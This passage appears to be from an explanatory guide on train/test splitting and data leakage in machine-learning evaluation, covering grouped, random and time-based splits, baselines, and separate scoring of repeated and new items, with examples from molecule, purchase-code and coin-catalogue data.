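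Grouping can also change what kinds of items the test set contains. When one component is too large for the test set, the test items have to come from the other components. In the molecule dataset, a molecule outside the giant component was heavier than one inside it 88.1 per cent of the time. The grouping rule allowed a fixed number of differences between neighbours, and large molecules are less likely to stay within such a limit. Oga and colleagues conclude that the split tests larger molecules as well as unfamiliar ones. The coin rule could similarly leave a text test set with unusually long targets, since long entries seldom differ in exactly one word. Comparing the lengths and kinds of target in each set would show whether this has happened.

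A baseline that ignores the input can also reveal a changed mix. For the California purchase data, Gupta included a program that always predicts the most common code. At one level of detail, its accuracy was 4.9 per cent with the random split and 7.0 per cent with the grouped one. This program cannot benefit from repeated descriptions, so the difference must come from the mix of codes.

Switching to a grouped split can raise or lower the overall score, so the change doesn't cleanly measure leakage. *The Neighbour's Label* (2026) reports an example from models that predict what kind of utterance comes next in a conversation. With a row-by-row split, the training data can include a neighbouring turn from the same conversation as a test example. This helps some predictions and hurts others, depending on whether the next utterance is of the same kind as the last one. On two datasets, a nearest-neighbour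 model had a lower overall score with the leaky split than with the grouped one.

Grouping may also make little difference. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) trained classifiers to tell from a model's internal activations whether it had been fine-tuned on right or wrong answers. Keeping all the rows for a question together lowered the AUC, a measure of accuracy that runs up to 1, by less than 0.007 for most models and by 0.019 at most. In such a case, the grouped split still rules out one explanation for a high score.

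Scores on a new split are not comparable with published scores on the old one. The most reliable solution is to retrain the earlier models on the new split. If that is impractical, a researcher can at least run a copy baseline on both splits. Models that use none of the training data need no retraining, and their old outputs remain valid for any items that are in both test sets. *Building a Dataset for Music Sample Identification* (2026) introduces a larger dataset and puts every component with items from two older benchmarks into the test set, so that a model trained on the new data can still be tested on the old benchmarks.

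### When real use repeats outputs too

For systems that reuse stock replies or common database queries, a test set with no outputs repeated from the training set may be unrealistic. However, a random split will not necessarily contain these repeats in realistic proportions either.

With the purchase data, Gupta also tried training on earlier purchases and testing on later ones, which is closer to how a company would use the model. The table sets this split beside the random and grouped ones. It gives the share of test lines whose description also occurs in training, and the accuracy of DistilBERT on the most detailed codes:

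| Split | California: repeated | California: accuracy | Washington: repeated | Washington: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 60.7% | 43.8% | 61.2% | 87.1% |
| By time | 51.9% | 40.4% | 27.2% | 84.9% |
| Grouped by description | 0% | 40.4% | 0% | 83.0% |

In Washington, the share of repeats was more than twice as high with the random split as it would have been in later purchases. A developer who wants to include natural repetition in the test set should therefore split by time, as researchers have done with commits, and measure how much repetition remains.

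The two equal scores for California hide different results. With the split by time, DistilBERT classified 53.1 per cent of the repeated lines correctly and 27.1 per cent of the new ones. Separate scores are more useful than either total, because a developer can weight them by the repeat rate expected in use. The museum's model scored 70 per cent on repeated entries and 20 per cent on new ones. If the curators expect 30 per cent of future photographs to show types of coin that they have already catalogued, the estimate is

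0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 20 = 35 per cent

When the repeat rate is high, the repeated part of the work may not need a model. In Gupta's commercial product, the share of purchase lines with a code rose from about half to between 98.3 and 99.3 per cent, and most of the increase came from looking up items in the customers' own records. The total score for such a product measures the service customers receive, so the model's contribution is better judged by the score on new descriptions.

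The choice of split depends on what will be new when people use the model:

| What the model will meet | What to keep in one set |
|---|---|
| New texts from known people | All rows with the same text |
| Known texts from new people | All rows from the same person |
| New texts from new people | All rows with the same person or text, discarding those that mix the two sides |
| Later work from the same organisation | All rows from the same period, with repeated and new targets scored separately |

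When a paper makes more than one of these claims, or when earlier work used a random split, the researchers can report scores on both splits and label each score with the claim it supports. Gupta kept the random split in the public benchmark to approximate what earlier papers had reported. Each split needs its own validation set, built by the same rule as its test set, because repeated targets can also affect the choice of checkpoint.
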